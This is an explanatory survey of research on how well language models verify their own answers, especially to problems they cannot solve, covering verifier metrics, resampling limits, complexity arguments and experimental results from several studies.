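# How Well Language Models Check Their Own Answers to Problems They Cannot Solve

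## What does it mean for a model to check its own answers, and how is the check scored?

Self-verification means asking a language model whether an answer it has just produced is correct. A language model is a program, trained on a very large body of text, that continues a prompt one word or part of a word at a time. The same program can therefore write a solution and then, given a second prompt, judge it. Developers use these judgements to choose which of several answers to show a user and which of a model's outputs to train it on next. Self-verification is most appealing for problems without an answer key, where an expert's judgement is expensive or unavailable. The model often cannot solve these problems, and researchers disagree about how far its judgements on them can be trusted.

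The solver, which many papers call the generator, is the model that produces an answer. The verifier judges whether that answer is right without seeing the correct answer. In self-verification, the same model does both.

Suppose the problem is to count the positive whole numbers that divide 360. The solver factorises 360 as 2³ × 3² × 5, multiplies the exponents 3, 2 and 1, and answers 6. The correct rule is to add one to each exponent before multiplying, which gives 4 × 3 × 2 = 24. The model then receives the problem and the answer 6 in a fresh prompt, and must judge whether the answer is correct. If it starts listing divisors, it finds a seventh when it reaches 8 and rejects the answer. If it works the problem again by the same faulty rule, it gets 6 and accepts the answer.

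*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) points out that a language model typically has no explicit way to distinguish text it wrote from text someone else gave it. A model checking its own answer therefore has no special access to how the answer was produced. It reads the answer as it would read anyone else's, except that the answer reflects the model's own tendencies to make errors.

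### Forms of the check

The check that needs the least computation asks the model for a single letter. Kadavath and colleagues gave a model a question, a proposed answer and two options, (A) True and (B) False, and measured the probability it assigned to (A), which they call P(True). In one variant, the prompt also included five answers the model had sampled for the same question, including the one being judged. This helped a good deal on short-answer tasks and less on programming and mathematical word problems.

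In many later studies, the verifier writes about the answer before judging it. *Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu et al., 2025) studies "generative verifiers", models that reason through a proposed solution in prose and finish with a verdict such as "Correct" or "Incorrect". *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh et al., 2022) asks for a critique, which is a short statement of what is wrong with the answer, along with a yes-or-no judgement of whether the answer has any flaw.

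Unlike a bare probability, a written check lets a reader see whether the verifier rejected an answer for the right reason. *When Verification Fails* (2026) sorts self-verification results this way. In its baseline condition on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, the verifier rejected 75 wrong solutions and identified the actual error in 19 of them. On AIME, a school mathematics competition, it identified the error in 30 of 117. The other rejections were correct by luck, since the stated reason was wrong or irrelevant. Measures based only on verdicts give these rejections full credit, so the scores that follow, if anything, overstate how well a verifier identifies the errors in the solutions it rejects.

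A verifier can also return a number, as in *Mind the Gap* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), where models grade each answer from 1 to 10 and justify the grade. Researchers then choose a threshold for accepting answers, either a fixed grade or a rule such as "keep the top tenth". With a lower threshold, the verifier accepts more correct answers but also more wrong ones. To compare verifiers without choosing a threshold, researchers use the AUROC, which *Parallel Test-Time Scaling with Multi-Sequence Verifiers* (2026) defines as the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. A verifier that guesses gets an AUROC of 0.5.

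Finally, the verifier can choose among several samples. The simplest method, best-of-N, scores each sample and keeps the one with the highest score. Song and colleagues also ran knock-out tournaments, in which the verifier compares answers two at a time until one remains. Both methods select an answer even when every sample is wrong, which matters for hard problems. A verifier that gives a verdict on each answer can instead reject them all.

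### Hard for whom?

A model's pass rate on a problem is the probability that one sampled answer is correct. Zhou and colleagues estimate it by sampling 64 answers and calculating the fraction that are correct. They average the pass rates of 15 models to get a difficulty score for the problem that does not depend on any single model.

A problem's average pass rate across the 15 models can differ from the solver's own pass rate. An average of 0.2 could mean that each model solves the problem one time in five, or that three models always solve it and the other twelve never do. A problem is beyond a solver's competence when that solver's own pass rate is at or near zero, and an average over other models cannot establish this.

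A problem's average difficulty across models is still a fair guide to whether a given model can solve it, because models tend to fail on the same problems. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) compared two small open models, Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Gemma-7B, on 128 problems from the MATH benchmark of competition questions. Their pass rates correlated at 0.80, and on 38 of the problems both models were right less than 5% of the time. The "hardest quarter" by average difficulty will therefore include many problems that a given weak solver can't solve, but also some that a strong solver regularly gets right. Results for that quarter combine both kinds of problem.

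Averaging over problems hides as much variation as averaging over models. Llama-3-8B-Instruct solved the problems in that set 27% of the time on average. If every problem had been equally hard for it, ten attempts would have produced at least one correct answer on 96% of them. The actual figure was 61%, because the model almost never solved 44 of the 128 problems. The fraction of problems for which at least one of k samples is correct is called pass@k, or coverage. For a single problem with pass rate p, pass@k is the probability 1 − (1 − p)^k.

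Whether a model's pass rate counts as "at or near zero" also depends on how many samples a researcher draws. *The Detection-Extraction Gap* (2026) treats a problem as unsolvable for a model when four sampled answers are all wrong. This defines difficulty separately for each model, and it labeled 43 problems unsolvable for a 32-billion-parameter model running without its extended reasoning and 51 for an 8-billion-parameter model. But a model with a 30% pass rate on a problem will give four wrong answers in a row about a quarter of the time. Sixty-four wrong answers in a row are much stronger evidence, but are still compatible with a pass rate of 3 or 4%.

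### Two rates, and what follows from them

The correct acceptance rate, t, is the share of correct answers that the verifier accepts, and the false acceptance rate, f, is the share of wrong answers that it accepts. Most papers call these the true positive rate (TPR) and the false positive rate (FPR). Some report the true negative rate, which is 1 − f. *When Verification Fails* counts the rejection of a correct solution as a false positive, because it defines a positive as a detected error, so readers who apply the usual definition will read its table backwards.

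Describing a verifier requires two rates, the share of correct answers it accepts (t) and the share of wrong answers it accepts (f). Plain accuracy, the share of verdicts that are right, is misleading on hard problems. If 99 answers in 100 are wrong, a verifier that rejects everything is 99% accurate. Kadavath and colleagues found a similar problem with the Brier score, the mean squared distance between a stated probability and the outcome (1 for correct, 0 for wrong). On programming tasks, the score did not improve with model size because the small models' programs almost always failed, so giving every program a low probability produced a nearly perfect score. Zhou and colleagues avoid this problem by reporting balanced accuracy, the average of t and 1 − f, which is 50% for a verifier that always rejects.

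An overall error rate also doesn't show whether a verifier tends to accept wrong answers or reject right ones. *Verification Mirage* (2026), which studied self-verification of answers to questions about medical images, pooled decisions from 30 combinations of model and dataset. The adjusted odds of a wrong verdict were 56 times higher when the answer was wrong than when it was right, so these verifiers' main problem was false acceptance.

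Someone who uses a verifier mostly wants to know something else, namely how far to trust an answer that has passed. That is precision, the share of accepted answers that are correct. For a solver with pass rate p,

precision = t·p / (t·p + f·(1 − p)).

The numerator counts answers that are correct and accepted, and the denominator counts all accepted answers. The relation is easier to work with in odds. Before the check, the odds that an answer is correct are p to 1 − p. Acceptance multiplies those odds by t/f.

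Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, subtract the solver's accuracy from this to get verifier gain:

verifier gain = precision − solver accuracy.

They define the gain this way because of rejection sampling, or resampling, in which the solver keeps producing answers until the verifier accepts one. With enough attempts, the chance that the accepted answer is correct approaches the verifier's precision, so the gain measures how much the verifier improves accuracy in the long run. They tested this prediction on 144 pairings of 12 solvers with 12 verifiers. The correlation between predicted and actual improvement grew considerably stronger when they raised the maximum number of attempts from three to ten, as expected, because the gain describes the improvement with unlimited attempts.

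Song and colleagues define a more general measure, the generation-verification gap. Each answer gets a weight that depends on the verifier's score, and the gap is the accuracy of the reweighted answers minus the accuracy of the original ones:

gap = (accuracy after filtering or reweighting) − (accuracy before).

With a yes-or-no verdict the weights are 1 and 0, and on a single problem the gap equals the verifier gain. (Other authors use the term more loosely. *The Future of Facts* (2026) lists several phenomena that go by the name, among them the difference between recalling a fact and recognising it.)

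Over a set of problems, the gap and the gain can differ greatly. Suppose one problem has a pass rate of 0.8 and another has a pass rate of 0, and the verifier accepts every answer to the first and none to the second. In the pooled answers, 80% of the accepted ones are correct, compared with 40% of the whole, so the gain is 40 points. But the gap is zero when computed problem by problem, because the verifier only identified the harder problem and never separated right answers from wrong ones on the same problem. Saunders and colleagues compared answers to the same question for this reason. The effect is modest in Iyengar's data on software repairs, where a model that judged patches had an AUROC of 0.79 over all patches pooled and 0.75 within a single task.

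Papers also differ in how they score a problem when the verifier rejects every attempt. Zhou and colleagues use the solver's unfiltered pass rate, Lu and colleagues keep the last attempt, and Iyengar counts the problem as a failure. The choice hardly matters on easy problems, but on hard ones it can determine whether checking appears to help or hurt. It also matters when there are few attempts. In the software task, filtering a single attempt through the verifier at a threshold of 0.5 lowered the success rate from 32.5% to 25.1%, because the verifier rejected correct patches and there was no second attempt.

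There remains the relative gap. Song and colleagues introduced it because a solver that is already right 99% of the time leaves a verifier one point to gain, however good the verifier is. For each problem they divide the gap by the room left for improvement, and then average:

relative gap = average over problems of (accuracy after − p) / (1 − p).

A value of 1 means that the filter removes every error, and 0 means that it changes nothing. Dividing by 1 − p corrects for the limited room for improvement on easy problems. On hard problems, 1 − p is close to 1, so the division has almost no effect.

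### One checker, harder problems

Now fix the verifier. Let it accept 90% of correct answers and 30% of wrong ones on every problem, easy or hard, and let only the solver's pass rate fall. For a thousand answers to a problem at each level:

| Pass rate p | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Precision | Verifier gain | Relative gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 720 of 800 | 60 of 200 | 92% | 12 points | 0.62 |
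| 0.1 | 90 of 100 | 270 of 900 | 25% | 15 points | 0.17 |
| 0.01 | 9 of 10 | 297 of 990 | 3% | 2 points | 0.02 |
| 0 | none to accept | 300 of 1,000 | 0% | 0 points | 0 |

In every row, acceptance triples the odds that an answer is correct, because the verifier accepts 90% of correct answers and 30% of wrong ones. The chance that an accepted answer is right still depends on the pass rate. At a pass rate of 0.8, the odds rise from 4:1 to 12:1, so an accepted answer has about a 92% chance of being right. At 0.01, they rise from 1:99 to 1:33, so the chance is only about 3%.

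Precision falls all the way down the table, while the gain rises from 12 points to 15 and then drops sharply. With these rates, the gain peaks at about 27 points near a pass rate of 0.37, where there are many wrong answers to remove and still enough correct ones to keep. The relative gap falls throughout. For this verifier it equals exactly 2p/(1 + 2p), where p is the pass rate, so it depends only on the pass rate. A researcher who saw only that last column, with problems sorted by difficulty, might well conclude, wrongly, that the model gets worse at checking as problems get harder, or, reading from bottom to top, that a model's checking improves as it grows more capable.

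Iyengar reports how eight language models judged answers by Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct to 500 MATH problems. On average, the judges accepted 93% of the correct answers and 51% of the wrong ones, a weaker check than the one in the table, which uses rates of 0.9 and 0.3. If the judges' rates held on every problem, precision for a solver with a pass rate of 0.1 would be 17% instead of 25%. These rates are pooled, though, and come mostly from models judging another model's work. Acceptance rates may well change with difficulty, which would have to be measured.

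### Sampling until something passes

Resampling seems to offer a way out. If the solver is right once in a hundred tries, let it try a hundred times or more and let the verifier find the good one. Iyengar gives the exact probability that this works. Let s be the chance that the verifier accepts a random answer, so that s = t·p + f·(1 − p). If attempts on a problem are independent, and the procedure returns one of the accepted answers out of N at random, then

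P(returned answer is correct) = precision × (1 − (1 − s)^N).

The second factor is the chance that the verifier accepts at least one sample, and it quickly approaches 1 as the number of samples, N, grows. The first factor does not depend on N. In the third row of the table, a hundred samples include a correct answer 63% of the time, but the procedure returns a correct answer only 3% of the time. Drawing more samples would raise the 63% but not the 3%.

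Picking the top-scored sample instead of any accepted one still leaves a ceiling. In Iyengar's analysis, that ceiling is the precision among the very highest-scored answers, which can be better or worse than the precision among all accepted answers. Selecting by a combined score from many judges and reward models reached 86 to 93% on the MATH problems, compared with about 81% when selecting by judges' verdicts. On GPQA, the same combined score reached about 43%, below the 46 to 49% from a single judge call.

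When the pass rate is zero, the formula gives zero for any N and any verifier. Every answer the verifier accepts is wrong, so a procedure that samples until one passes can only return a wrong answer. With the verifier in the table, the chance of this happening within ten attempts is 97%. A verifier that accepted only 1% of wrong answers would take a hundred attempts on average to accept one, but that answer would still be wrong. The only good outcome on such a problem is that the verifier rejects every attempt until the budget runs out and the user gets no answer. Lu and colleagues' result on long-run precision therefore requires the solver to have some chance of being right.

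Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) showed in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* that an imperfect verifier limits the accuracy a model can reach by resampling. Their verifiers were unit tests, which run a piece of code and compare its output with the expected one. They used the original tests from two benchmarks of short programming tasks, HumanEval and MBPP, then ran the programs that passed against the far more thorough tests of the extended versions, HumanEval+ and MBPP+. Many of these programs failed. For several weak models, even the accuracy among programs that passed the original tests was below what GPT-4o achieved in one attempt, so those models could not match GPT-4o however many times they were resampled.

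They also found that the proportion of wrong programs among those returned grew with the number of attempts allowed. Each attempt is independent of the last, but the solver gets through the easy tasks in a few tries, so the later attempts all go to tasks on which its pass rate is low, and precision is low on those tasks too. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) derives the corresponding result for a single answer: the more attempts a model needed before one passed, the more likely the passing answer is to be wrong. When Stroebl and colleagues subtracted four points for each wrong program returned and added one for each correct one, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four models they examined, even with no penalty for computation.

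Unlike a model's own judgement, unit tests are fixed, do not share the solver's misconceptions, and in this set-up never rejected a correct program. The ceiling exists whenever f is above zero, regardless of those differences. For a model that judges its own work, the values of t, f and p determine how low the ceiling is.

### Three claims that sound alike

"Models are worse at checking answers to hard problems" can mean that the verifier accepts a larger share of wrong answers (f rises), that a larger share of the answers it accepts are wrong (precision falls), or that checking adds less to solving, as measured by the gain or one of the gaps. In the table, f never changes and precision falls at every step. Whether checking adds less in the second row than in the first depends on whether it is measured by the gain or the relative gap.

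Results on HumanEval show how easily these measures are confused. Stroebl and colleagues report that weaker models produce more false positives. Iyengar reports the reverse for 17 models: wrong programs passed the original tests 1.5% of the time when they came from Vicuna-7B, a small early chat model, and 31% of the time when they came from GPT-4o. Iyengar presents this as a replication. Both findings can be right, because the denominators differ. Stroebl and colleagues plot the share of passing programs that were correct, which is precision. Iyengar reports the share of wrong programs that passed, which is f. If, for illustration, the weak model solved 10% of tasks, the strong one solved 90%, and the tests passed every correct program, then 12% of the weak model's passing programs would be wrong, compared with 3% of the strong model's, even though a wrong program from the strong model is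 about twenty times more likely to pass.

On problems the model cannot solve, precision and gain are both zero whatever the verifier does, so neither measures how well it checks. Only the false acceptance rate, which is how often the verifier accepts a wrong answer, still distinguishes a good verifier from a bad one.

### Where the question came from

Two papers from the summer of 2022 framed the question roughly as it is framed now. In one, Kadavath and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic tested four models of 0.8 to 52 billion parameters on trivia, arithmetic, word prediction, mathematical word problems and programming. They compared each model's overall accuracy with its accuracy on the answers to which it gave a P(True) above one half. Accuracy on those answers was substantially higher, and the difference, now called verifier gain, grew with model size. They suggested that verification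 therefore improves faster than generation. But larger models also solved more of the problems, and verifier gain grows as pass rates rise from zero even if the checker stays the same. In the table, it goes from 2 points in the third row to 15 in the second. This effect explains part of the growth they found. Their other measures also improved with size on most tasks, so the suggestion may still be correct, but the accuracy comparison doesn't establish it. They also found that models of every size were better at telling right answers from wrong ones when the answers came from smaller models than when they were the model's own.

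Saunders and colleagues at OpenAI had focused on that complication a month earlier. Their models summarized passages on a given topic, judged whether summaries had flaws, and wrote critiques for human readers. They found that larger models were better judges, but the flaws in their answers were also subtler. To see which trend had the stronger effect, they had each model pick the better of two of its own answers and measured how much this improved on giving a single answer. The improvement was positive on nearly every task, and the exceptions were tasks that a model could not do at all. On summaries, the improvement may have grown slightly with model size.

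## Should checking be easier than solving?

Whether checking an answer is easier than solving the problem depends on the task, and for a language model it also depends on how the model does the checking. A completed Sudoku takes a minute to check and can take an hour to solve. People who expect language models to judge better than they solve usually have cases like this in mind. Wei's *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* lists several more, along with others where checking is no easier. Checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers takes about as much work as adding them, fact-checking an essay can take longer than writing it, and a diet that can be proposed in one sentence takes years to test.

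### The argument from complexity

Computational complexity theory, which studies how much work problems require, makes the Sudoku intuition precise. A graph is a set of points, some of them joined by lines. Suppose the task is to colour each point red, green or blue so that no line joins two points of the same colour. A graph with 50 points has 3⁵⁰ possible colourings, or about 7 × 10²³. Some methods avoid trying them all, but in the worst case every known method takes time that grows exponentially with the number of points. Checking a proposed colouring only requires looking at each line once, and a graph with 50 points has at most 1,225 lines.

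Graph colouring is in a class of problems called NP. A yes-or-no problem is in NP if every "yes" has a short certificate, which is evidence that a fixed procedure can check in polynomial time (a number of steps that grows like n² or n³, say, and not like 2ⁿ). For graph colouring, the certificate is the colouring itself. Most computer scientists believe that some problems in NP cannot be solved in polynomial time, but nobody has proved it, and the question is known as P versus NP. *The Future of Facts* therefore overstates the case when it calls generating a solution "provably harder" than checking one.

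The argument applies to a language model only if the answer comes with a short certificate and the model carries out the checking procedure. A short Python program reliably checks every edge of a graph, but a model asked whether a colouring of the same graph is valid may not. In *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models*, Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2024) argue that a task's complexity should matter little if models work by approximate retrieval, recalling something similar from their training text.

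Even a model that tries to follow the procedure can make mistakes. Suppose it judges each line correctly 99% of the time, and the graph has 300 lines. It will wrongly reject about 95% of valid colourings, though it will hardly ever accept an invalid one. Complexity theorists count the steps in a check and assume that the checker performs each of them correctly.

### Answers without certificates

Many answers come with no certificate, or evidence that they are correct. If a model answers that 360 has 24 divisors, a verifier has to count them again to check. Most competition mathematics benchmarks ask for a final answer of this sort. Wei points out that an answer key makes checking trivial, but somebody must have solved the problem first.

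A model cannot use reasoning to check a fact such as whether an obscure person was born on 7 March. Lu and colleagues found that checking raised accuracy more on logical and mathematical tasks than on tasks that depend on recalling facts. Song and colleagues also examined this contrast, using Sudoku and trivia.

Proofs lie somewhere in between. A program can check a proof written in a formal language, because every step is spelled out. But a proof in ordinary prose leaves out steps that a reader has to fill in to be sure it is correct, so checking it includes some of the work of solving the problem.

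In *An Enigma of Artificial Reason*, Sun, Yeo and colleagues (2026) tested how well models notice flawed reasoning behind a correct answer. They took correct solutions to school and competition mathematics problems and damaged the reasoning, in some cases by deleting an essential step, but kept the final answer. Nine models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5, each solved at least 94.7% of the original problems. When the models graded the damaged solutions, Claude Fable 5 did best, marking 83.4% as flawed, while GPT-5 marked 51.6%. All nine did particularly poorly on solutions with deleted steps, although their instructions explained that a missing step counts as a flaw.

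The 195 people in the study were also close to chance on deleted steps, so part of the difficulty may be that readers disagree about which steps a solution can skip. The models' written reasoning shows that they often solved the problem themselves and then checked that the answers matched. This works well for catching wrong answers to easy problems. When both the answer and the reasoning were wrong, every model detected at least 97.4% of the bad solutions. But a model that checks this way doesn't benefit if checking could have been easier than solving, and on a problem it cannot solve, it has no right answer to compare with.

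A claim that no solution exists is even harder to certify. A single example proves that a graph has a three-colouring, but proving that it has none requires ruling out every possibility. Whether there is a kind of short certificate that works for all such graphs is another open question, known as NP versus co-NP. The same difficulty arises whenever an answer is claimed to be complete or the best possible. *Grading the Graders* (2026) notes that common checks such as substitution "cannot prove that *no* candidate was missed." Substituting x = 3 into x² = 9 confirms that 3 is a solution, but it does not reveal that −3 is missing.

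A single input on which a computer program fails proves the program wrong, but a short list of inputs on which it succeeds doesn't prove it right, because it might fail on another. Similarly, when a verifier looks for errors in an answer and finds none, that is evidence that the answer is correct only if the verifier would probably have found an error had there been one.

### If a model generates well, does it also check well?

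*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) connects generation with checking without requiring certificates. Its theorem concerns base models, which have been trained to predict text but not yet trained further to act as assistants. Roughly, it states that a base model that often misjudges whether statements are valid must also generate many errors.

In the simplest version, every plausible statement belongs either to a set V of valid statements or to a set E of errors. The training text contains only valid statements. A test of classification then draws half of its examples from the training distribution and the other half uniformly at random from E. The classifier uses the model's own probabilities: it labels a statement valid if the model would generate it with a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of errors, and invalid otherwise. Kalai and colleagues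 prove that

generation error ≥ 2 × classification error − |V|/|E| − δ.

The generation error is the probability that the model produces a statement from E. The term |V|/|E| is small when there are many more errors than valid statements. The last term, δ, measures miscalibration as the difference between how often the model generates statements above the threshold and how often such statements occur in the training distribution. The version with prompts has the same form, but its ratio is the largest number of valid answers to any prompt divided by the smallest number of errors for any prompt.

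The bound follows from a short calculation. Twice the classification error equals the share of random errors the classifier accepts plus the share of valid examples it rejects.

- Each accepted error has a model probability above 1/|E|. The share of errors accepted is therefore no greater than the probability that the model generates one of them.
- The share of valid examples rejected differs by at most δ from the probability that the model generates a statement below the threshold. Such a statement is either an error or one of at most |V| valid statements, each with a probability of at most 1/|E|.

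Adding the two parts gives the total probability of generating an error, plus at most |V|/|E| and δ.

To illustrate the bound, suppose the training text always gives a date when asked for a person's birthday, and a model with no information about that birthday spreads its probability evenly over 365 dates. There are 364 wrong dates and two valid replies, the right date and "I don't know". Each date has a probability of 1/365, just under the threshold of 1/364, so the classifier rejects every date, including the right one, and gets half of the test wrong. The theorem implies that the model errs at least 99.5% of the time when it names a date, and the actual rate is 99.7%.

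The inequality also limits how often a good generator can misclassify answers. If errors greatly outnumber valid answers, a well-calibrated base model that produces errors 4% of the time misclassifies at most about 2% of the test examples. This supports the idea that generating is harder than classifying.

For problems that a model cannot solve, however, the limit is useless. If every answer is wrong, the generation error is 100%, so the theorem allows a classification error of 50%, the same as guessing. Even a low average generation error doesn't rule out guessing on the problems the model cannot solve. Suppose a model answers 96% of questions perfectly and classifies answers to them perfectly, but fails on the other 4% and guesses when classifying answers to those. Its generation error is 4% and its classification error is 2%, the most the theorem permits.

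The test is also poorly suited to judging self-verification because it draws its errors evenly from all plausible errors, whereas a model that checks its own work sees the errors it tends to make. Suppose a model gives the right birthday a probability of 60%, one wrong date 30%, and all the other dates 10% between them. The classifier accepts the right date and the favoured wrong date and rejects the other 363. Its error rate on the theorem's test is about 0.1%. But the favoured wrong date makes up three quarters of the wrong answers the model produces, so the classifier's false acceptance rate on those answers is 75%.

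That classifier also differs from a model that answers the question "is this correct?". A model that cannot colour a graph might still be able to check a proposed colouring line by line. It would be an excellent verifier, even if its probability of generating a given colouring had almost no relation to whether the colouring was valid. A model could also answer the question worse than its probabilities would suggest. The theorem does not bound how well the model answers in either case. The bound is also less informative for the assistants that people use than for base models, because the training that turns a base model into an assistant can make it less well calibrated, which increases δ and weakens the bound.

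### GPT-4 and the sound checker

Stechly and colleagues tested self-verification on puzzles where the complexity argument should hold. In Game of 24, the solver combines four numbers by arithmetic to make 24. In graph colouring, it receives a graph and the smallest number of colours that suffice, so it only has to find a colouring, not prove that fewer colours would fail. In Blocksworld, it plans a sequence of moves to rearrange blocks, and Mystery Blocksworld is the same puzzle with the vocabulary disguised. A simple program can check a proposed solution to any of these puzzles.

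The researchers gave GPT-4 a hundred problems of each kind. In the self-critique condition, GPT-4 proposed a solution and then, in a separate prompt, judged and criticised it. If it rejected the solution, it tried again using its criticism and the history of earlier attempts, for up to 15 rounds. In another condition, a sound checker, which is a program that never makes a mistake, judged the solutions instead. The table shows GPT-4's verdicts on proposed solutions and the share of problems solved. The sound checker's figures are from the version in which GPT-4 learned only whether its last attempt was wrong.

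| Task | Wrong solutions accepted | Correct solutions rejected | Solved in one attempt | Solved with self-critique | Solved with a sound checker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game of 24 | 10.4% | 20.7% | 5% | 3% | 36% |
| Graph colouring | 6.5% | 95.8% | 16% | 2% | 38% |
| Blocksworld | 18.6% | 15.5% | 40% | 55% | 60% |
| Mystery Blocksworld | 0.5% | 97.1% | 4% | 0% | 10% |

Self-critique lowered GPT-4's score in every domain except Blocksworld. In graph colouring and Mystery Blocksworld, the score fell because GPT-4 rejected nearly every correct solution and then replaced it with something worse. Its verdicts on colourings carried no useful information. It accepted 5 of 118 correct colourings and 25 of 382 wrong ones, so an accepted colouring was, if anything, slightly less likely to be right than a rejected one. Its verdicts were 72.4% accurate, whereas rejecting every colouring would have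 been 76.4% accurate.

The two versions of Blocksworld are the best evidence on whether GPT-4 was following a procedure when it checked plans. The disguised version changes the words but not the rules, so checking a plan takes the same steps in both. Yet GPT-4 accepted 85% of correct plans in the original version and only 3% in the disguised one. Changing the names would not have affected a checker that followed the rules step by step. The drop fits Stechly and colleagues' suspicion that the model relied on familiarity, although disguised rules could also be easier to misapply.

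GPT-4's written criticisms of colourings cited lines that did not exist and got the colours of points wrong. Such errors make a verifier more likely to reject a valid colouring, as in the 300-line example, because one imagined clash is enough to rule it out. In Game of 24, GPT-4 sometimes worked out that an expression equalled 24 but still marked it wrong.

Most of the sound checker's benefit came from providing a reliable way to stop. When the researchers dropped the feedback and asked GPT-4 the same question up to 25 times until the checker accepted an answer, GPT-4 solved 42% of the Game of 24 problems and 44% of the colouring problems, more than with any kind of feedback. Stechly and colleagues conclude that the content of the feedback hardly matters, but it did matter in Blocksworld, where telling GPT-4 about the first error in its plan raised its score from 60% to 87%, compared with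 72% for 25 independent attempts.

GPT-4 dates from 2023, and newer models check much more carefully, so its error rates don't predict how current models would do on these puzzles. But the experiment shows that a model can write fluent criticism and still fail at a checking task that is easy in the complexity-theory sense.

One remedy is to have the model write a checking program and let a computer run it. *VerifierBench* (2026) tests this with 19 recent models that write executable checks for the work of AI agents. Depending on the model, the programs rejected between 79.2% and 96.3% of invalid solutions but accepted only 21.1% to 70.2% of valid ones. On coding tasks, they accepted 40.2% of valid solutions on average. Since a computer runs a program exactly as written, many of these programs presumably tested for the wrong requirements. For tasks less clearly defined than graph colouring,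 it is hard to work out what a correct solution must satisfy.

### Less accurate at checking than at solving

*Rethinking LLMs as Verifiers*, a paper from a 2026 workshop at the machine-learning conference ICLR, found that models were often less accurate at verifying solutions than at solving the same tasks. This held across several benchmarks and model families, for multiple-choice reasoning, programming and multi-step problems. The models accepted correct solutions more reliably than they rejected incorrect ones, and they tended to miss small errors in nearly correct solutions. Giving them explicit criteria improved their accuracy at verifying.

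GPT-4 had the opposite bias on colourings, as did the programs in *VerifierBench* on agents' work. The difference likely comes from the kind of checking involved. A verifier that must check a long list of separate conditions will reject a correct solution if it misjudges any one of them, while a verifier that reads an argument for flaws will accept a flawed one if it notices nothing wrong.

Comparing the accuracy of solving with the accuracy of checking doesn't settle whether checking is worthwhile. Suppose a solver is right 95% of the time and a verifier is right 90% of the time, on correct and wrong answers alike. Although the verifier is less accurate, its acceptance raises the odds that an answer is correct from 19:1 to 171:1, so more than 99% of accepted answers are correct. On very hard problems, the comparison can favor checking even when the checking is useless. A model that solves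 none of them has a solving accuracy of zero, which it could beat as a verifier by guessing at random. A finding that models solve better than they verify can therefore only come from problems they have a fair chance of solving. It doesn't show how well they judge answers to problems they always fail.

### Recognising a fact before recalling it

Answers to factual questions have no certificates, so the complexity argument gives no reason to expect checking them to be easier than producing them. But people often recognise a name they could not recall. *The Future of Facts* looks for the same pattern in models and examines when in training it appears.

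The experiments used 150 invented facts, such as the cure for a disease that doesn't exist, so the models could not have seen them before. The researchers trained eight open models, with roughly 3 to 14 billion parameters, on ten paraphrases of each fact. After each pass through the data, they asked every model to supply the missing answer, to confirm the true one and to reject a false one. They combined the scores for confirming and rejecting into a balanced accuracy.

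In every model, verification improved before generation. For a while, the models could recognise facts at rates well above chance but hardly ever produced them. With more training, generation caught up and the gap usually closed, though it never did in the 3.8-billion-parameter Phi-4 Mini. The training loss, which developers use to track learning, did not show when the gap opened or closed.

The gap between recognising and producing answers returned when the models later learned unrelated facts. Their ability to produce the original answers collapsed, while their ability to recognise them declined more slowly and levelled off at a higher point. Larger models and models trained for longer on the original facts kept more of their ability to recognise the answers.

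Commercial models showed a similar pattern with real facts. The researchers asked GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash about stock-index closing prices, basketball scores and winning lottery numbers from 2002 to 2024. The models could neither produce nor verify the facts with the least coverage. They were better at verifying than producing somewhat better-known facts, and did both well for the best-known. On basketball games from around 2013, GPT-5.4 gave the right score 50% of the time, but when checking scores it accepted 80% of the correct ones and rejected 88% of the incorrect ones. More reasoning made little difference to the models' overall accuracy at either task.

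The invented facts are evidence that a model can check an answer it cannot produce. They also show that a problem can be "beyond the solver's competence" in two ways. The model may have learned enough to recognise the right answer, or it may have learned nothing useful and be unable to verify the answer either. Pass rates do not distinguish these cases because they are near zero in both.

But the researchers supplied the wrong answers themselves and did not test whether models could use this ability to choose among their own attempts. This may explain why *The Future of Facts* finds a clear advantage for checking facts, while Lu and colleagues, whose verifiers judged model-generated answers, found comparatively little to gain. A wrong answer that a model has generated is already plausible by that model's own standards.

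How well the models rejected a false answer depended on where it came from. After the researchers trained them on an updated version of an invented fact, the models gave the new answer when asked, but confirmed both the old and the new one. The new training text did not state that the old answer was now wrong. The commercial models had a milder form of the same problem with the Billboard Hot 100, a weekly chart of popular songs. They were less likely to reject a song that had held the same position in a nearby week than a random song from the top ten, and they did worst with songs from the week just before or after. A model that misremembers a chart position may well name one of these songs.

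## Do models accept wrong answers more often as problems get harder?

Direct evidence is mixed on whether models accept wrong answers more often as problems get harder. Ordinary chat models reject many more correct answers on harder problems, but the share of wrong answers they accept (the false acceptance rate) follows no consistent trend. Two models that reason at length before giving a verdict did accept more wrong answers on harder problems. Most of these verdicts concern answers that other models wrote, though, and there are reasons to expect different results when a model checks its own wrong answers. A model that misremembers a fact may well confirm its own mistake, and this might happen more often the less the model knows, which would make the false acceptance rate rise with difficulty.

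### Fifteen models judging one another

Zhou and colleagues ran the most thorough study of this question. They used 15 models (GPT-4o and 14 open models with 2 to 72 billion parameters) and 4,444 problems from 12 benchmarks. Eight of the benchmarks cover mathematics, from school word problems to olympiad questions, one has college-level multiple-choice questions, and three test reasoning in ordinary language.

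From each model's 64 attempts at a problem, the researchers picked eight for judging, four correct and four wrong where possible. If a model produced fewer than four correct answers, they kept all of those and filled the remaining places with wrong ones. Every model judged answers from all 15 models, including its own. To see the effect of difficulty, the researchers split the problems into four equal groups by average pass rate.

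Zhou and colleagues found no clear trend in how often verifiers accepted wrong answers as problems got harder. Some verifiers accepted more of them on hard problems and some accepted fewer. This was true in all three subject areas, whether the researchers pooled all the answers in a group or calculated the rates problem by problem. Verifiers did accept correct answers less often as problems got harder. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of the errors that automatic verifiers make, reports that one verifier rejected 0.6% of correct answers in the easiest quarter of the problems and 49.0% in the hardest.

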